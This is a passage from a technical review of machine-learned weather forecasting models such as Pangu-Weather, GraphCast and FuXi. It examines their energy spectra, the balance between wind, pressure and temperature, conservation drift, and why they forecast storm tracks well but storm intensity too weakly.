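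#### How much depends on the threshold

The threshold of half the energy corresponds to about 71% of the amplitude and has no special physical significance. Kasteleyn and colleagues chose it after trying four thresholds. At day ten, GraphCast is at 702 km with a 30% threshold, 2,107 km with 70% and 6,672 km with 90%. NeuralGCM stays at or near its floor up to the 70% threshold, but 90% moves it to 2,502 km, coarser than Pangu-Weather's 1,668 km. The team rejected 90% partly because they thought this ordering contradicted NeuralGCM's established ability to retain fine detail. That reasoning partly assumes the ranking that the test is meant to measure, although a 90% threshold also picks up small departures from ERA5 at large scales, which are a poor guide to smoothing.

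Even at 50%, the values in the same table of thresholds differ slightly from those in the main table. At day ten, they are 520 km for Pangu-Weather, 1,251 km for GraphCast and 3,639 km for FuXi. Unlike the main values, these correspond to whole wavenumbers, so the main values may be averages of cut-offs found separately for each forecast. The order of the models is the same in both tables.

Figures from different studies therefore aren't directly comparable. Subich and colleagues found 1,250 km for GraphCast at day five, based on an energy loss of 25% and all variables combined. PhysMetrics.Weather reports nearly the same number, but for day ten, a loss of 50%, and the 500 hPa wind alone.

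Effective resolution also depends on the variable. At day ten, GraphCast's is 817 km for wind at 850 hPa and 1,251 km for humidity at 500 hPa. NeuralGCM reached the floor for wind but loses some fine detail in humidity, ending at 389 km. Its equations move the air on the large scale, but a neural network supplies the effects of clouds and other fine processes, so there is less reason to expect the same result for moisture.

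#### Why FuXi seems both too smooth and too noisy

Kasteleyn and colleagues say that FuXi generates excess energy at fine scales, possibly from noise between neighbouring grid points. Yet its effective resolution at day ten is by far the coarsest in the table.

A forecast can have a coarse effective resolution and still hold too much energy at the smallest scales. Effective resolution is the wavelength at which a forecast's energy first falls below half of ERA5's, going from longer waves to shorter ones, so energy at still shorter wavelengths doesn't affect it. FuXi's value in the table of thresholds, 3,639 km, corresponds to wavenumber 11. This would mean that FuXi has lost half the energy in waves the size of large weather systems while holding too much in the finest ones. Its design may explain the loss, because training its second network on days six to ten rewards smoothing even at large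 scales.

The other two spectral scores don't show whether a forecast has too much or too little energy at each scale, which requires the full curve. The spectral residual is the root mean square difference between the logarithms of the two spectra, so an excess counts the same as a shortage. The spectral divergence first scales each spectrum to a total of 1, then measures how many wavenumbers the energy would have to move, on average, to turn one into the other. FuXi's divergence at day ten is 5.1, compared with 2.8 for GraphCast and 1.6 for Pangu-Weather. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to the fine-scale excess, but a loss beginning at wavenumber 11 would also raise the score, and waves of that size hold far more energy than the finest ones.

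#### Sharpness and accuracy from day to day

Kasteleyn and colleagues also tested whether Pangu-Weather's sharper forecasts were more accurate. Across the daily forecasts for 2020, effective resolution accounted for less than 3% of the variation in RMSE at every lead time tested. They conclude that the physical measures add information that RMSE lacks. Because the comparison covers different days for one model, it cannot show whether models with lower RMSE tend to be smoother.

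### What is missing in the mesoscale

To look more closely at the energy that Pangu-Weather loses, Li and colleagues compared its 11-day forecast from 10 July 2021 with forecasts by MPAS, an American numerical model, on grids of 30 and 15 km. All three runs started from ERA5. For the first eight days, Pangu-Weather predicted the height of the 500 hPa surface with a lower RMSE than either MPAS run. MPAS ran with fixed sea surface temperatures, which probably raised its errors.

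The ranking reversed at small scales. At 850 and 300 hPa, Pangu-Weather's kinetic energy spectrum matched ERA5's up to about wavenumber 40, a wavelength of 1,000 km. At smaller scales, it fell below those of both ERA5 and MPAS and did not reproduce the −5/3 slope. At 100 hPa, in the lower stratosphere, the energy loss began at about 2,000 km.

Li and colleagues then split the wind into a rotational part, which swirls, and a divergent part, which spreads out or flows together. Where air flows together, it has to rise or sink, so the divergent part is closely linked to vertical motion and storms. At 300 hPa and a wavelength of 400 km, Pangu-Weather had 56% of ERA5's rotational energy but only 25% of its divergent energy. A spectrum of the total wind hides this difference because the rotational part is much larger at that height.

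They also calculated how much energy passed from larger to smaller scales in the layer between 400 and 250 hPa. At the same 400 km wavelength, this transfer was 0.038 watts per square metre in Pangu-Weather and 0.064 in ERA5. At about 1,000 km, the two were almost equal. The calculation omits terms that depend on vertical velocity, which Pangu-Weather does not produce, so it covers only part of the energy budget.

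A single forecast from one July is weak evidence, and Li and colleagues warn against extending their findings to other models. But Bonavita's winter forecasts and the full year in PhysMetrics.Weather show the same loss. Li and colleagues put Pangu-Weather's effective resolution at around 1,000 km and Bonavita puts it at 500 to 700 km, both based on roughly where the curves separate. Kasteleyn and colleagues put it at about 505 km by day ten, based on the scale at which half the energy has been lost.

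Numerical models also have a coarser effective resolution than their grid spacing, because they damp the shortest waves to keep the calculation stable. Li and colleagues assume an effective resolution of eight grid lengths for MPAS, or 240 km on the 30 km grid. *Effective resolution in high resolution global atmospheric models for climate studies* examines six climate models and reports an effective resolution of roughly 200 km for the best. As their grids became finer, the models' effective resolution improved less than proportionally. Pangu-Weather's 505 km should be compared with figures like these rather than with its 28 km grid spacing.

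### What a spectrum cannot show

ERA5 is smoother than the atmosphere. According to Li and colleagues, the corrections that observations make to ERA5 contain no waves shorter than about 157 km (wavenumber 255). Finer detail comes from the reanalysis's forecast model, which damps its shortest waves. A network could therefore match ERA5's spectrum perfectly and still have less energy at small scales than the atmosphere does.

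Kasteleyn and colleagues measured the effect by repeating their test with the IFS analysis as the reference. At 12 hours, the spectral residual of the IFS fell from 0.71 to 0.05, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 1.45 to 2.13. The comparison with ERA5 had in effect counted the IFS's extra detail as error. But the effective resolution of the three fully learned models at day ten changed by less than 3%, because they lose half their energy at scales where ERA5 and the IFS analysis still agree.

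A spectrum also contains no information about where anything is, because squaring the strength of each pattern discards its phase. If a forecast shifted the whole weather map 30° to the east, its spectrum would be exactly the same, although every storm would be in the wrong place. Scrambling the phases at random would also leave the energy at each wavenumber unchanged, but it would replace fronts and storms with shapeless blotches.

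Random noise that differs from one grid point to the next can restore a deficient spectrum, because it adds a little energy at every scale. The addition is too small to notice at large scales, but at small scales it can replace the energy that smoothing removed. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* reports that the energy in GenCast's ensembles at scales below about 400 km drifts upwards with lead time and levels off as white noise would. Li and colleagues found two peaks, near wavenumbers 300 and 500, in the spectrum of vertical motion they derived from Pangu-Weather, and considered them likely artefacts. Subich and colleagues tracked both the energy and the correlation with the truth at each wavenumber. The correlation helps reveal added noise, which raises the energy without raising the correlation.

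### Is the missing energy an error?

The argument for smooth forecasts is that a model should not include details it cannot predict. Beucler and colleagues write that the smoothing is "not necessarily a defect", since it contributes to high large-scale skill and keeps long forecasts stable. Rasp and colleagues describe it as hedging, and accept that forecasts of average weather are enough for some uses. On this view, ERA5's spectrum is the wrong standard for a forecast that averages possible outcomes.

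If this defence is right, the spectra should lose energy only where the weather is unpredictable, and only to the extent that it is. Pangu-Weather's forecasts are already smoother than the ECMWF ensemble mean on the first day, which contradicts the defence unless that ensemble badly underestimates the early uncertainty.

At longer lead times, the models may be too sharp for the defence that their blurring correctly expresses uncertainty. By the $r^2$ rule, a forecast should keep half the energy at a given scale only if its correlation with the truth there is about 0.71. On day ten, which is close to the practical limit of prediction in the middle latitudes, GraphCast keeps half its energy at 1,127 km. A correlation that high is unlikely for waves of that size so far ahead, so GraphCast probably has more energy there than a true average would. FuXi's 3,128 km is the worst figure in the table,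 but by the same standard it could be the closest to a correct expression of uncertainty, apart from any noise at fine scales.

Even a perfect average leaves out the range of likely outcomes, which a forecaster needs. In a single smooth forecast, the same weak wind could mean that every likely outcome is calm, or that a violent storm will pass somewhere nearby but the model cannot predict where.

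## Do the winds, pressures and temperatures in a learned forecast fit together?

A kinetic energy spectrum describes only the wind, so it cannot show whether the wind fits the forecast's pressure and temperature. Researchers check this with a few standard relations, none of which holds exactly in real weather. A realistic forecast should therefore depart from them about as much as a reanalysis or a numerical forecast does.

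### The balances

Weather data usually come on surfaces of constant pressure, where a low appears as a dip in the surface. The slope of the geopotential $\Phi$ then gives the pressure gradient force. Where the Coriolis force cancels it exactly, the wind is the geostrophic wind, with eastward and northward components

$$u_g = -\frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial y}, \qquad v_g = \frac{1}{f}\frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial x}$$

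Here $x$ points east, $y$ points north, and $f = 2\Omega\sin\varphi$ is the Coriolis parameter, where $\Omega$ is the Earth's rotation rate and $\varphi$ is the latitude. At 45° latitude, a pressure surface that drops by 100 m over 1,000 km corresponds to a geostrophic wind of about 9.5 m/s. The ageostrophic wind is the actual wind minus the geostrophic wind. The balance fails near the equator, where $f$ approaches zero.

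Air circling a low also experiences a centrifugal force. Including it gives gradient wind balance, in which $V$ is the wind speed around the centre and $r$ the distance from it:

$$\frac{V^2}{r} + fV = \frac{\partial \Phi}{\partial r}$$

For a 30 m/s wind 300 km from the centre of a storm at 50° latitude, the two terms on the left are nearly equal. The geostrophic formula, which omits the first term, gives 57 m/s for the same slope.

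In the vertical, the weight of the air nearly cancels the upward pressure force. This hydrostatic balance ties the thickness of a layer to its temperature:

$$\Phi_{500} - \Phi_{850} = R_d\,\bar{T}_v \ln\frac{850}{500}$$

$R_d$ is the gas constant for dry air, and $\bar{T}_v$ is the layer's mean virtual temperature (the temperature with a small correction for moisture). If the layer between 850 and 500 hPa warms by 1 K, it must thicken by about 16 m.

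The last relation connects the horizontal wind to rising and sinking air. Two quantities describe the rotational and divergent parts of the wind. The vorticity $\zeta = \partial v/\partial x - \partial u/\partial y$ measures how fast the air spins, and the divergence $\delta = \partial u/\partial x + \partial v/\partial y$ measures how fast it spreads out. The geostrophic wind has almost no divergence, so nearly all of it comes from the ageostrophic wind. The continuity equation gives the vertical motion that the divergence implies:

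$$\omega(p) = \omega(p_s) - \int_{p_s}^{p} \delta \, dp$$

Here $\omega$ is the rate at which the pressure of a moving parcel of air changes, and $p_s$ is the surface pressure. Dividing $-\omega$ by gravity and the air's density gives the approximate vertical velocity. If air converges at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per second throughout the layer from 1000 to 500 hPa, it rises at about 7 cm/s at the top.

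### Winds that follow the pressure too closely

Bonavita calculated the geostrophic and ageostrophic winds in Pangu-Weather's forecasts at all latitudes above 20°. Both were weaker than in ERA5, and both weakened further as the lead time grew from 12 hours to five days. The ageostrophic wind weakened proportionally more, so its ratio to the geostrophic wind fell. In the IFS forecasts, all three quantities stayed close to ERA5.

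He concludes that Pangu-Weather's wind and pressure forecasts become increasingly inconsistent with each other. But a falling ratio means that the forecast winds follow the pressure pattern more closely than real winds do. They depart too little from geostrophic balance, and such departures accompany active weather. In a three-day forecast for 24 November 2018, for example, Pangu-Weather's large-scale pressure pattern at 200 hPa looked plausible, but its ageostrophic winds (the part of the wind that departs from this balance) were too weak.

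The divergent wind showed the same fault. Bonavita divided the global average size of the divergence by that of the vorticity. The ratio fell steadily with lead time in Pangu-Weather but stayed about constant in the IFS and in the older IFS version used to produce ERA5. This agrees with the July 2021 forecast that Li and colleagues examined, in which Pangu-Weather lost far more divergent energy than rotational energy.

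Pangu-Weather does not forecast vertical velocity, so Bonavita derived it from the horizontal winds between 1000 and 500 hPa. He first tested the method on an ERA5 hindcast, a forecast of past weather by the model behind ERA5, because that model also calculates vertical velocity directly. The derived and directly calculated velocities looked similar over oceans and low ground but not over mountains, where some pressure surfaces lie underground, so he averaged only over the sea. Pangu-Weather's vertical velocities were about 40% smaller than those derived in the same way from the hindcasts, which have the same nominal resolution, and about half those of the finer-resolution IFS. Much of the drop occurred in the first 24 hours.

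The averages for geostrophic balance and vertical velocity cover only three or four days in September 2023. That is enough global data to reveal a gap of 40%, but not to show how the gap varies with the season. Bonavita's explanation is that divergent and ageostrophic winds are harder to predict than the balanced flow, and that the network learns what it can predict.

### Noise in the pressure field

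Departures from balance can also be too large. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (Pasquini, Baatsen and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of Storm Poly, which hit the Netherlands on 5 July 2023. It compared Bris, a learned model from the Norwegian Meteorological Institute, with MEPS, a numerical model. Bris's grid points are 2.5 km apart over northern Europe, the same spacing as in MEPS, and about 31 km apart elsewhere. Its developers trained it on 43 years of ERA5, then fine-tuned it on 3.3 years of data that included 2.5 km analyses from MEPS.

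Bris did well on RMSE, the usual score, with lower errors than MEPS for wind both near the ground and at 500 hPa. MEPS was generally better for sea-level pressure and 500 hPa geopotential, except at lead times of 60 to 66 hours.

The team tested geostrophic balance only where it should nearly hold, at points with a Rossby number below 0.1. The Rossby number is the acceleration of air as it moves through the wind pattern divided by the Coriolis force. At those points, the typical ageostrophic wind at 500 hPa was consistently larger in Bris than in MEPS or the analysis. It grew with lead time in Bris but stayed small and stable in MEPS.

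The cause was fine-scale noise in Bris's geopotential. Calculating a geostrophic wind means dividing a height difference by a distance, so small errors matter more on a finer grid. At 55° latitude, an error of 1 m in the height difference between points 5 km apart adds about 16 m/s of false geostrophic wind. Between points 56 km apart (two intervals on a quarter-degree grid), the same error adds only 1.5 m/s. An error of 1 m has little effect on the RMSE of a forecast several days ahead.

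Pasquini and colleagues then replaced each value with the average over a square of 13 by 13 grid points, about 32 km wide. The noise disappeared, and Bris's departures from balance came close to those of MEPS and the analysis. However, the averaging also removes most of the detail that a 2.5 km grid provides. The square is about as wide as the grid spacing of ERA5, on which Bris was mostly trained. The team suggests that the short fine-tuning period or the design of the graph network may have caused the noise, but the cause remains unclear.

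Bris had both this noise and the usual smoothing. Its winds varied too little at wavelengths of 30 to 300 km and too much below 20 km, while its geopotential varied too much at all wavelengths below 100 km. So between 30 and 100 km, the pressure field varied too much and the wind field too little.

#### Inside the storm

Closer to the centre of Poly, the team tested gradient wind balance at 850 hPa, after fitting a smooth surface to the geopotential within 125 km of the centre to remove the noise. In a 30-hour forecast, Bris's winds mostly stayed within 5 m/s of gradient balance, while those of MEPS and the analysis departed from it by up to 15 m/s. Some of that departure is physical, because the storm's eastward motion strengthened the winds on its southern side and weakened them on its northern side. Bris reproduced this asymmetry too weakly. With the noise removed, its forecasts were too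 close to balance, like Pangu-Weather's.

Unlike Pangu-Weather, Bris forecasts vertical velocity directly, so this can be compared with the divergence of the horizontal wind. Between 500 and 400 hPa, the two matched in MEPS and the analysis, as the continuity equation requires. In Bris they matched moderately well along the broad band of rising air around the storm, but not at all at fine scales. Bris did better on hydrostatic balance, with an average departure very similar to that of MEPS, although it missed some of the local departures near the fronts.

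#### Storm Ciarán

Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, studied the storm that struck north-west Europe on 2 November 2023. They compared FourCastNet, FourCastNet v2, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast with several numerical models. The learned models forecast a central pressure of 951 to 955 hPa two days ahead, compared with 954 hPa in the analyses. But their strongest near-surface winds were only 25 to 26 m/s, compared with 30 m/s in ERA5 and 34 m/s in the finer IFS analysis.

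One possible explanation is that the learned models did not reproduce the relationship between wind and pressure. To test this, the team calculated geostrophic and gradient winds at 850 hPa from 18-hour forecasts. The calculated winds were noisy for several learned models, including Bris, because their geopotential fields were so rough. After the team smoothed all the fields to about 1° resolution, the calculated winds looked plausible in every model.

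Even then, the numerical models had the strongest actual winds. The two kinds of model did not clearly differ in their strongest gradient winds, and their actual winds departed from gradient balance in similar patterns and by similar amounts. Charlton-Perez and colleagues therefore could not conclude that the learned models had a different balance. They think the learned models more likely got the slope and curvature of the geopotential wrong. A forecast storm can have the right central pressure and still have winds that are too weak, because the wind depends on how steeply the pressure rises around the centre.

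The test had limited power to detect a failure of balance. Gradient wind depends on the curvature of the air's path, which the team had to estimate from the geopotential contours. The six-hourly data also gave little information about how the storm was changing, and smoothing to 1° removed any mismatch at finer scales.

### Five models over a full year

PhysMetrics.Weather covers daily forecasts for all of 2020, which are better evidence about ordinary weather than single storms are. For geostrophic balance, Kasteleyn and colleagues calculated the root mean square difference between the forecast wind and the geostrophic wind, leaving out latitudes below 10°. For hydrostatic balance, they calculated the error in the thickness equation. They then subtracted ERA5's value from each result. Zero means a forecast departs from balance as much as ERA5 does, a positive value means it departs more,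 and a negative value means it is too balanced.

| Model | Geostrophic, 12 h (m/s) | 120 h | 240 h | Hydrostatic, 12 h (m²/s²) | 120 h | 240 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.17 | −0.74 | −4.37 | −1.67 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.32 | −0.52 | −0.50 | −3.63 | −10.47 | −11.92 |
| Pangu-Weather | 0.95 | 1.74 | 1.76 | −4.33 | −11.23 | −12.26 |
| GraphCast | −0.25 | 0.40 | 2.08 | −3.98 | −17.72 | −19.45 |
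| FuXi | 4.90 | 16.65 | 28.79 | −10.08 | −13.68 | −33.63 |

Four of the five models stay within about 2 m/s of ERA5 for geostrophic balance, but FuXi exceeds ERA5 by nearly 29 m/s by day ten, a difference as large as the wind speed in a severe storm. Kasteleyn and colleagues describe this as a decoupling of wind and pressure. They suspect from FuXi's spectrum that its forecasts contain noise between neighbouring grid points. Such noise would have this effect, as it did in Bris.

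Pangu-Weather's positive scores seem to contradict Bonavita, who found its ageostrophic winds too weak. Differences between the two calculations could explain this. Bonavita left out everything within 20° of the equator, while PhysMetrics.Weather leaves out only 10°. At 10° latitude, the same error in the geopotential slope produces four times as much false geostrophic wind as at 45°. Squaring the differences also gives the largest ones more weight. A forecast could therefore have too little real ageostrophic wind and still get a positive score because of noise. The missing wind and the noise could also cancel, so GraphCast's score near zero at day five doesn't prove that its winds are realistic.

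The hydrostatic values for every model are below zero, and those of the learned models generally fall further as lead time grows. Kasteleyn and colleagues attribute this to smoothing, which leaves artificially balanced states. But the differences are small. GraphCast's −19 m²/s² at day ten amounts to about 0.13 K of layer temperature, since 1 K corresponds to about 152 m²/s². According to the same study, ERA5's imbalance comes mainly from interpolation between levels and data assimilation, so a lower value may partly mean that a network has not reproduced those artefacts.

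A third test compared how quickly temperature falls with height in different climate zones. All five models broadly reproduced ERA5's distribution of these rates, although the learned ones did less well in the southern middle latitudes by day ten. Pangu-Weather and NeuralGCM appeared to outperform the IFS, but this advantage disappeared with the IFS analysis as the reference.

#### Mass, water and energy

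The amount of dry air in the atmosphere does not change noticeably over ten days. The amounts of water and energy do change, through evaporation, rain and radiation, so PhysMetrics.Weather subtracts their trends in ERA5. The table gives the average drift over ten-day forecasts, in per cent per day. FuXi is missing because its archived forecasts do not include humidity.

| Model | Dry air | Water | Total energy |
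|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | +0.0003 | −0.1014 | −0.0101 |
| NeuralGCM | −0.0001 | +0.0183 | +0.0029 |
| Pangu-Weather | +0.0023 | −0.2703 | −0.0175 |
| GraphCast | −0.0031 | +0.1849 | −0.0023 |

Over ten days, Pangu-Weather loses about 2.7% of the atmosphere's water relative to ERA5, and GraphCast gains about 1.8%. The IFS loses 1%, so numerical models drift too. The changes in dry air are tiny by comparison, equivalent to 0.2 to 0.3 hPa of average surface pressure, but they are about ten times as large as in the IFS.

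GraphCast's total energy drifts less than the IFS's and slightly less than NeuralGCM's, but this may be a coincidence. The latent heat in water vapour makes up roughly 2% of the total energy in this calculation. GraphCast's extra water alone would therefore add about 0.004% a day, so its other forms of energy must be falling faster than the total.

NeuralGCM's result for dry air is weak evidence. Its archived forecasts lack surface pressure, so the team substituted ERA5's, and nearly all of the calculated mass comes from that pressure. They tested the substitution on the IFS and found similar long-term drifts with and without it. But the IFS barely drifts, so the test cannot show whether the substitution would hide a drift in another model. The water and energy figures depend much less on surface pressure.

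### Which relations survive averaging

Networks trained to minimize average error produce something close to an average of the possible outcomes, at least over the lead times used in training. Such an average may violate a physical relation that every individual outcome satisfies, unless the relation is linear.

A linear relation uses only sums, differences, slopes and multiplication by fixed numbers. If wind equals a linear operation $L$ on the geopotential in every possible outcome, then

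$$\mathbb{E}[L(\Phi)] = L(\mathbb{E}[\Phi])$$

so the average wind matches the average geopotential. Geostrophic balance is linear, as is the continuity equation. Hydrostatic balance is nearly so, apart from the small moisture correction. A perfect average of balanced states is therefore itself balanced, however blurred it looks.

Averaging also explains why the ratio of ageostrophic to geostrophic wind falls. The average forecast's ageostrophic wind is the average of the ageostrophic winds in the possible outcomes. These winds are less predictable than the geostrophic flow, so their directions vary more between outcomes and they cancel more when averaged. The same reasoning applies to divergence and vertical motion. Pangu-Weather's weak vertical velocities could therefore occur even if the model had learned how wind and pressure are related.

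Smoothing a map in space also preserves linear relations, as long as $f$ barely changes across the smoothing window. Smoothing helped in the Poly and Ciarán forecasts because it removed the noise but kept the larger-scale match between wind and pressure.

Real networks only approximate the average of the possible outcomes, so even linear relations can fail. A network minimizes squared error by weakening each pattern, and it weakens poorly predicted patterns more. If its predictions have a correlation with the truth of 0.9 for a pressure pattern and 0.8 for the corresponding wind, it keeps 90% of the pressure pattern's strength and 80% of the wind's, which makes the wind about 11% too weak for the pressure. An ideal network would avoid this by calculating the balanced wind from the pressure and predicting both equally well. Training on absolute error, as with Pangu-Weather, can add another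 mismatch, because the median of a sum generally differs from the sum of the medians when distributions are skewed.

#### Relations that averaging breaks

Wind speed is not a linear function of the wind's components, so a forecast that averages the possible winds can get the speed wrong. If the wind at some place is equally likely to be +10 or −10 m/s, the average forecast shows calm air, even though the speed is 10 m/s in both cases.

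Gradient wind balance is also nonlinear, because it contains $V^2$. This term dominates near the core of an intense cyclone, so for storms of the same size and shape, the pressure deficit at the centre is roughly proportional to the square of the wind speed. Suppose a storm is equally likely to have winds of 20 or 60 m/s. The average wind is 40 m/s. The deficits are proportional to 400 and 3,600, which average to 2,000, and a storm with that average deficit would have winds of about 45 m/s. A forecast that gives the average wind and the average pressure therefore has winds too weak for its pressure, even though each value minimises expected squared error.

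Averaging over different strengths of the same storm can't explain how weak the learned models' winds were in Storm Ciarán, although it seems to fit the fact that their gradient winds were much like those of the numerical models. The effect depends on the square of the uncertainty, and little uncertainty remains in an 18-hour forecast. If the possible winds were 40 and 50 m/s, the average would be 45 m/s and the average pressure deficit would imply 45.3 m/s, a difference of only 0.3 m/s. At 850 hPa, the learned models' strongest winds were about 2 to 6 m/s below ERA5's at that time. Errors in the shape of the pressure field are a better explanation.

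### What a wind-speed bias can show

A network that forecasts the two wind components separately can have wind speeds that are too low on average. This bias does not necessarily show that the network has difficulty learning correlations between variables, even though speed depends on both components together. A reader could draw that conclusion from the metrics in WeatherBench 2. For single forecasts, the benchmark scores the 850 hPa wind by the errors in its two components, but the near-surface wind by its speed. It also reports bias, the average of forecast minus truth.

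The average of the squared speed shows why the inference fails. With $\bar{u}$ and $\bar{v}$ as the average components,

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2+v^2] = \bar{u}^2+\bar{v}^2+\mathrm{Var}(u)+\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

The left side is the average squared speed over the possible outcomes, and $\bar{u}^2+\bar{v}^2$ is the squared speed of the average forecast. The second is smaller by the sum of the variances of $u$ and $v$, regardless of the correlation between them. A network could therefore represent every correlation perfectly and still have this bias if it returned the average wind, which is the forecast that minimizes the expected squared error for the wind vector.

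An ensemble allows a better test, because calculating wind speed in each member before averaging removes the bias that averaging causes. Any remaining bias has another source. For a single forecast, linear relations are more informative than speed, because an ideal average would satisfy them. Averaging cannot explain why Bris's vertical motion does not match its winds at fine scales, or why FuXi's wind and pressure become less consistent with each other. It also cannot explain changes in the mass of dry air, because averaging states of equal mass leaves the mass unchanged.

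## Why do learned models place storms well but make them too weak?

Forecasters describe a tropical cyclone, called a hurricane or typhoon depending on the ocean, mainly by its track and intensity. The track is the path of the storm's centre. The intensity is the strongest sustained wind near the surface, or sometimes the lowest pressure at the centre. Learned models trained to minimise average error forecast tracks about as well as the best numerical models, but their storms are far too weak.

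### Steering flow and storm core

A tropical cyclone drifts with the winds around it, called the steering flow. These winds belong to systems a thousand kilometres or more across, such as the subtropical high over the western Pacific, and learned models forecast systems of that size very well.

A storm's intensity depends on its core, where the strongest winds blow in a ring typically about 40 km from the centre. Their speed depends on the heat and moisture that the storm draws from the sea and on the thunderstorms near the centre. On a quarter-degree grid, points are about 28 km apart, so a ring 80 km across spans only about three grid intervals.

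Hu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving sources of uncertainty in AI weather forecasting*, found some evidence of this difference in a learned ensemble called Pangu-Bayes. It combines six variations of the atmospheric state with eight variations of the network's weights, so the team could study each source of uncertainty separately. In one group of forecasts, varying the atmosphere gave track errors about 27% lower than varying the weights, while varying the weights gave intensity errors only 2.5% lower than varying the atmosphere. The team chose these forecasts because they showed both contrasts, so both differences are probably exaggerated. In forecasts of Typhoon Khanun, the members with varied atmospheres showed the storm's coming turn and differed in where they placed the edge of the subtropical high.

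Although learned models generally have an advantage on track, *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that numerical models still do better when a storm changes direction abruptly. It also found that Pangu-Weather's forecast of Typhoon Khanun reproduced the low pressure and warm core of a tropical cyclone, but the core was too weak and too low, and the strong vertical winds were missing.

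### The 2023 season

*Evaluation of Tropical Cyclone Track and Intensity Forecasts* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough early test. The team ran GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet on northern-hemisphere storms from May to November 2023, a year absent from all the networks' training data. The sample contained more than 1,200 forecasts, all started from the analysis of the GFS, the main American global numerical model. The team graded them by the rules that the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) uses for its own forecasts, comparing them with the best track, an estimate of each storm's position and strength that forecasters compile afterwards.

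The learned models, except for the older FourCastNet, had track errors close to those of the IFS, which did better than the GFS. From day four, GraphCast had the smallest errors, up to 13% below those of the IFS, although the difference was not statistically significant. NHC forecasters rely heavily on averages of several models. Adding all four learned models to one such average reduced its five-day track error by 11%. Official forecasts at that range have improved by about 2% a year since 2001, so the reduction equals more than five years of progress at that rate.

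The average error of the learned models' intensity forecasts rose quickly and levelled off after three days at about 40 knots (21 m/s). The average bias was almost as large, so nearly every forecast was too weak. NHC's standard procedure, which shifts each forecast to match the storm's current strength, reduced the errors considerably. The adjusted errors were still larger than those of a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behaviour and the average behaviour of past storms, so by NHC's standards the models had no skill in forecasting intensity.

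Typhoon Doksuri, which struck the Philippines, Taiwan and China in July 2023, shows how large the error can be in a single storm. Bonavita found that forecasts made five and a half days ahead gave a central pressure of 986 hPa in Pangu-Weather and 957 hPa in the IFS, compared with an observed 944 hPa. The IFS storm was 13 hPa too weak but still an active typhoon, while Pangu-Weather's was 42 hPa too weak and only a shallow low. Bonavita attributes Pangu-Weather's weak storm to the small-scale energy missing from the model's spectra.

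### Three causes of weak storms

#### Weak storms in the training data

ERA5 underestimates the winds of tropical cyclones, so a network that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would underestimate them too. Even the operational IFS, which has finer resolution than ERA5, started its forecasts in the 2023 sample with winds about 20 knots below the best track. After 12 hours, the learned models' bias was larger than the IFS's, and it kept growing until about day three. DeMaria and colleagues infer that the training data cannot be the only cause.

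Their comparison leaves some doubt, because ERA5's storms are weaker than those in the operational analysis and could account for more than 20 knots. Comparing learned forecasts with ERA5 itself avoids this problem. Rice University's *AI weather models show promise for hurricane forecasts* describes such a study by Yanmo Weng, Avantika Gori and colleagues. They simulated about 200 storms from 2020 to 2025 in the North Atlantic and western North Pacific, all outside the models' training periods. Pangu-Weather and Aurora both reproduced the tracks and landfalls very well. Aurora's intensities were fairly close to ERA5's, but Pangu-Weather had larger biases in the strongest storms. Training on ERA5 therefore doesn't fully explain Pangu-Weather's errors. Aurora's storms can match ERA5's and still be weaker than real ones.

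#### A coarse grid

A value on a quarter-degree grid describes the wind over an area tens of kilometres wide, while the best track gives the strongest one-minute average wind anywhere in the storm. So even a perfect forecast on this grid would usually have a lower maximum than the best track.

However, the grid cannot explain why the storms weaken so much after the forecast begins. DeMaria and colleagues applied the tracking program they used for the learned models to GFS forecasts on the same quarter-degree grid. These forecasts had nearly the same intensity bias as the official GFS results, and the bias stayed roughly constant with lead time. The learned models started with the same storms on the same grid, but those storms lost much of their strength within a day.

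#### Averaging over position

Because of the double penalty, a network can lower its average error by making a storm weaker and wider. DeMaria and colleagues tested how much weakening this could cause with an idealised storm. Its wind speed $V$ at distance $r$ from the centre is

$$V = V_m\,\frac{r}{r_m}\ \ (r \le r_m), \qquad V = V_m\left(\frac{r_m}{r}\right)^{0.5}\ \ (r > r_m)$$

where $V_m$ is the strongest wind and $r_m$ is its distance from the centre. The storm began with $V_m$ at 53.3 knots, the average in the learned models' starting states, and $r_m$ at 40 km.

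The learned models' average track error reached about 300 km after five days, or roughly 15 km per six-hour step. So the team moved the storm by 15 km and found the values of $V_m$ and $r_m$ that minimized the squared difference between an unmoved storm and the moved one. They used this weaker, wider storm as the new starting point and repeated the procedure 28 times to represent a seven-day forecast.

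The idealised storm weakened throughout. Its $r_m$ had about doubled by day five, and its strongest wind levelled off near the value in the learned forecasts. Position error could therefore account for most of the weakening by the end of the week. It does not explain the first day, when the learned models' storms weakened much faster than the idealised one. DeMaria and colleagues suggest that training on ERA5 added to this early weakening, since the networks started from GFS storms but had learned from ERA5 storms.

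The close match at long lead times is probably partly luck. The experiment includes only the effect of position error, so if its result were exact, ERA5's weak storms would have no effect by day seven. It also assumes that the weakening from each step carries over fully into the next. The experiment shows that the mechanism is strong enough to matter, but it doesn't measure how much of the error the mechanism causes.

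The shape of the forecast storms supports the same explanation. In Pangu-Weather's forecast for Hurricane Lee, the inner winds weakened and the ring of strongest winds widened within 24 hours, while the real storm barely changed in strength. The Rice team found that Pangu-Weather and Aurora both made storm cores too large, especially in stronger storms. The team compared the forecasts with ERA5, so ERA5's weak storms cannot be the only cause. The winds also departed noticeably from gradient wind balance near the centre, even in storms that looked realistic.

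### Storms outside the tropics

Midlatitude cyclones are much larger, and a quarter-degree grid represents their overall structure well, but their most damaging winds often occur in narrow bands near fronts. *Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues, 2026) compares learned and numerical models by evaluating the cyclones themselves instead of comparing maps point by point, which can separate an error in a storm's strength from an error in its position. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies that report limitations in learned models' forecasts of extreme events, particularly their intensity.

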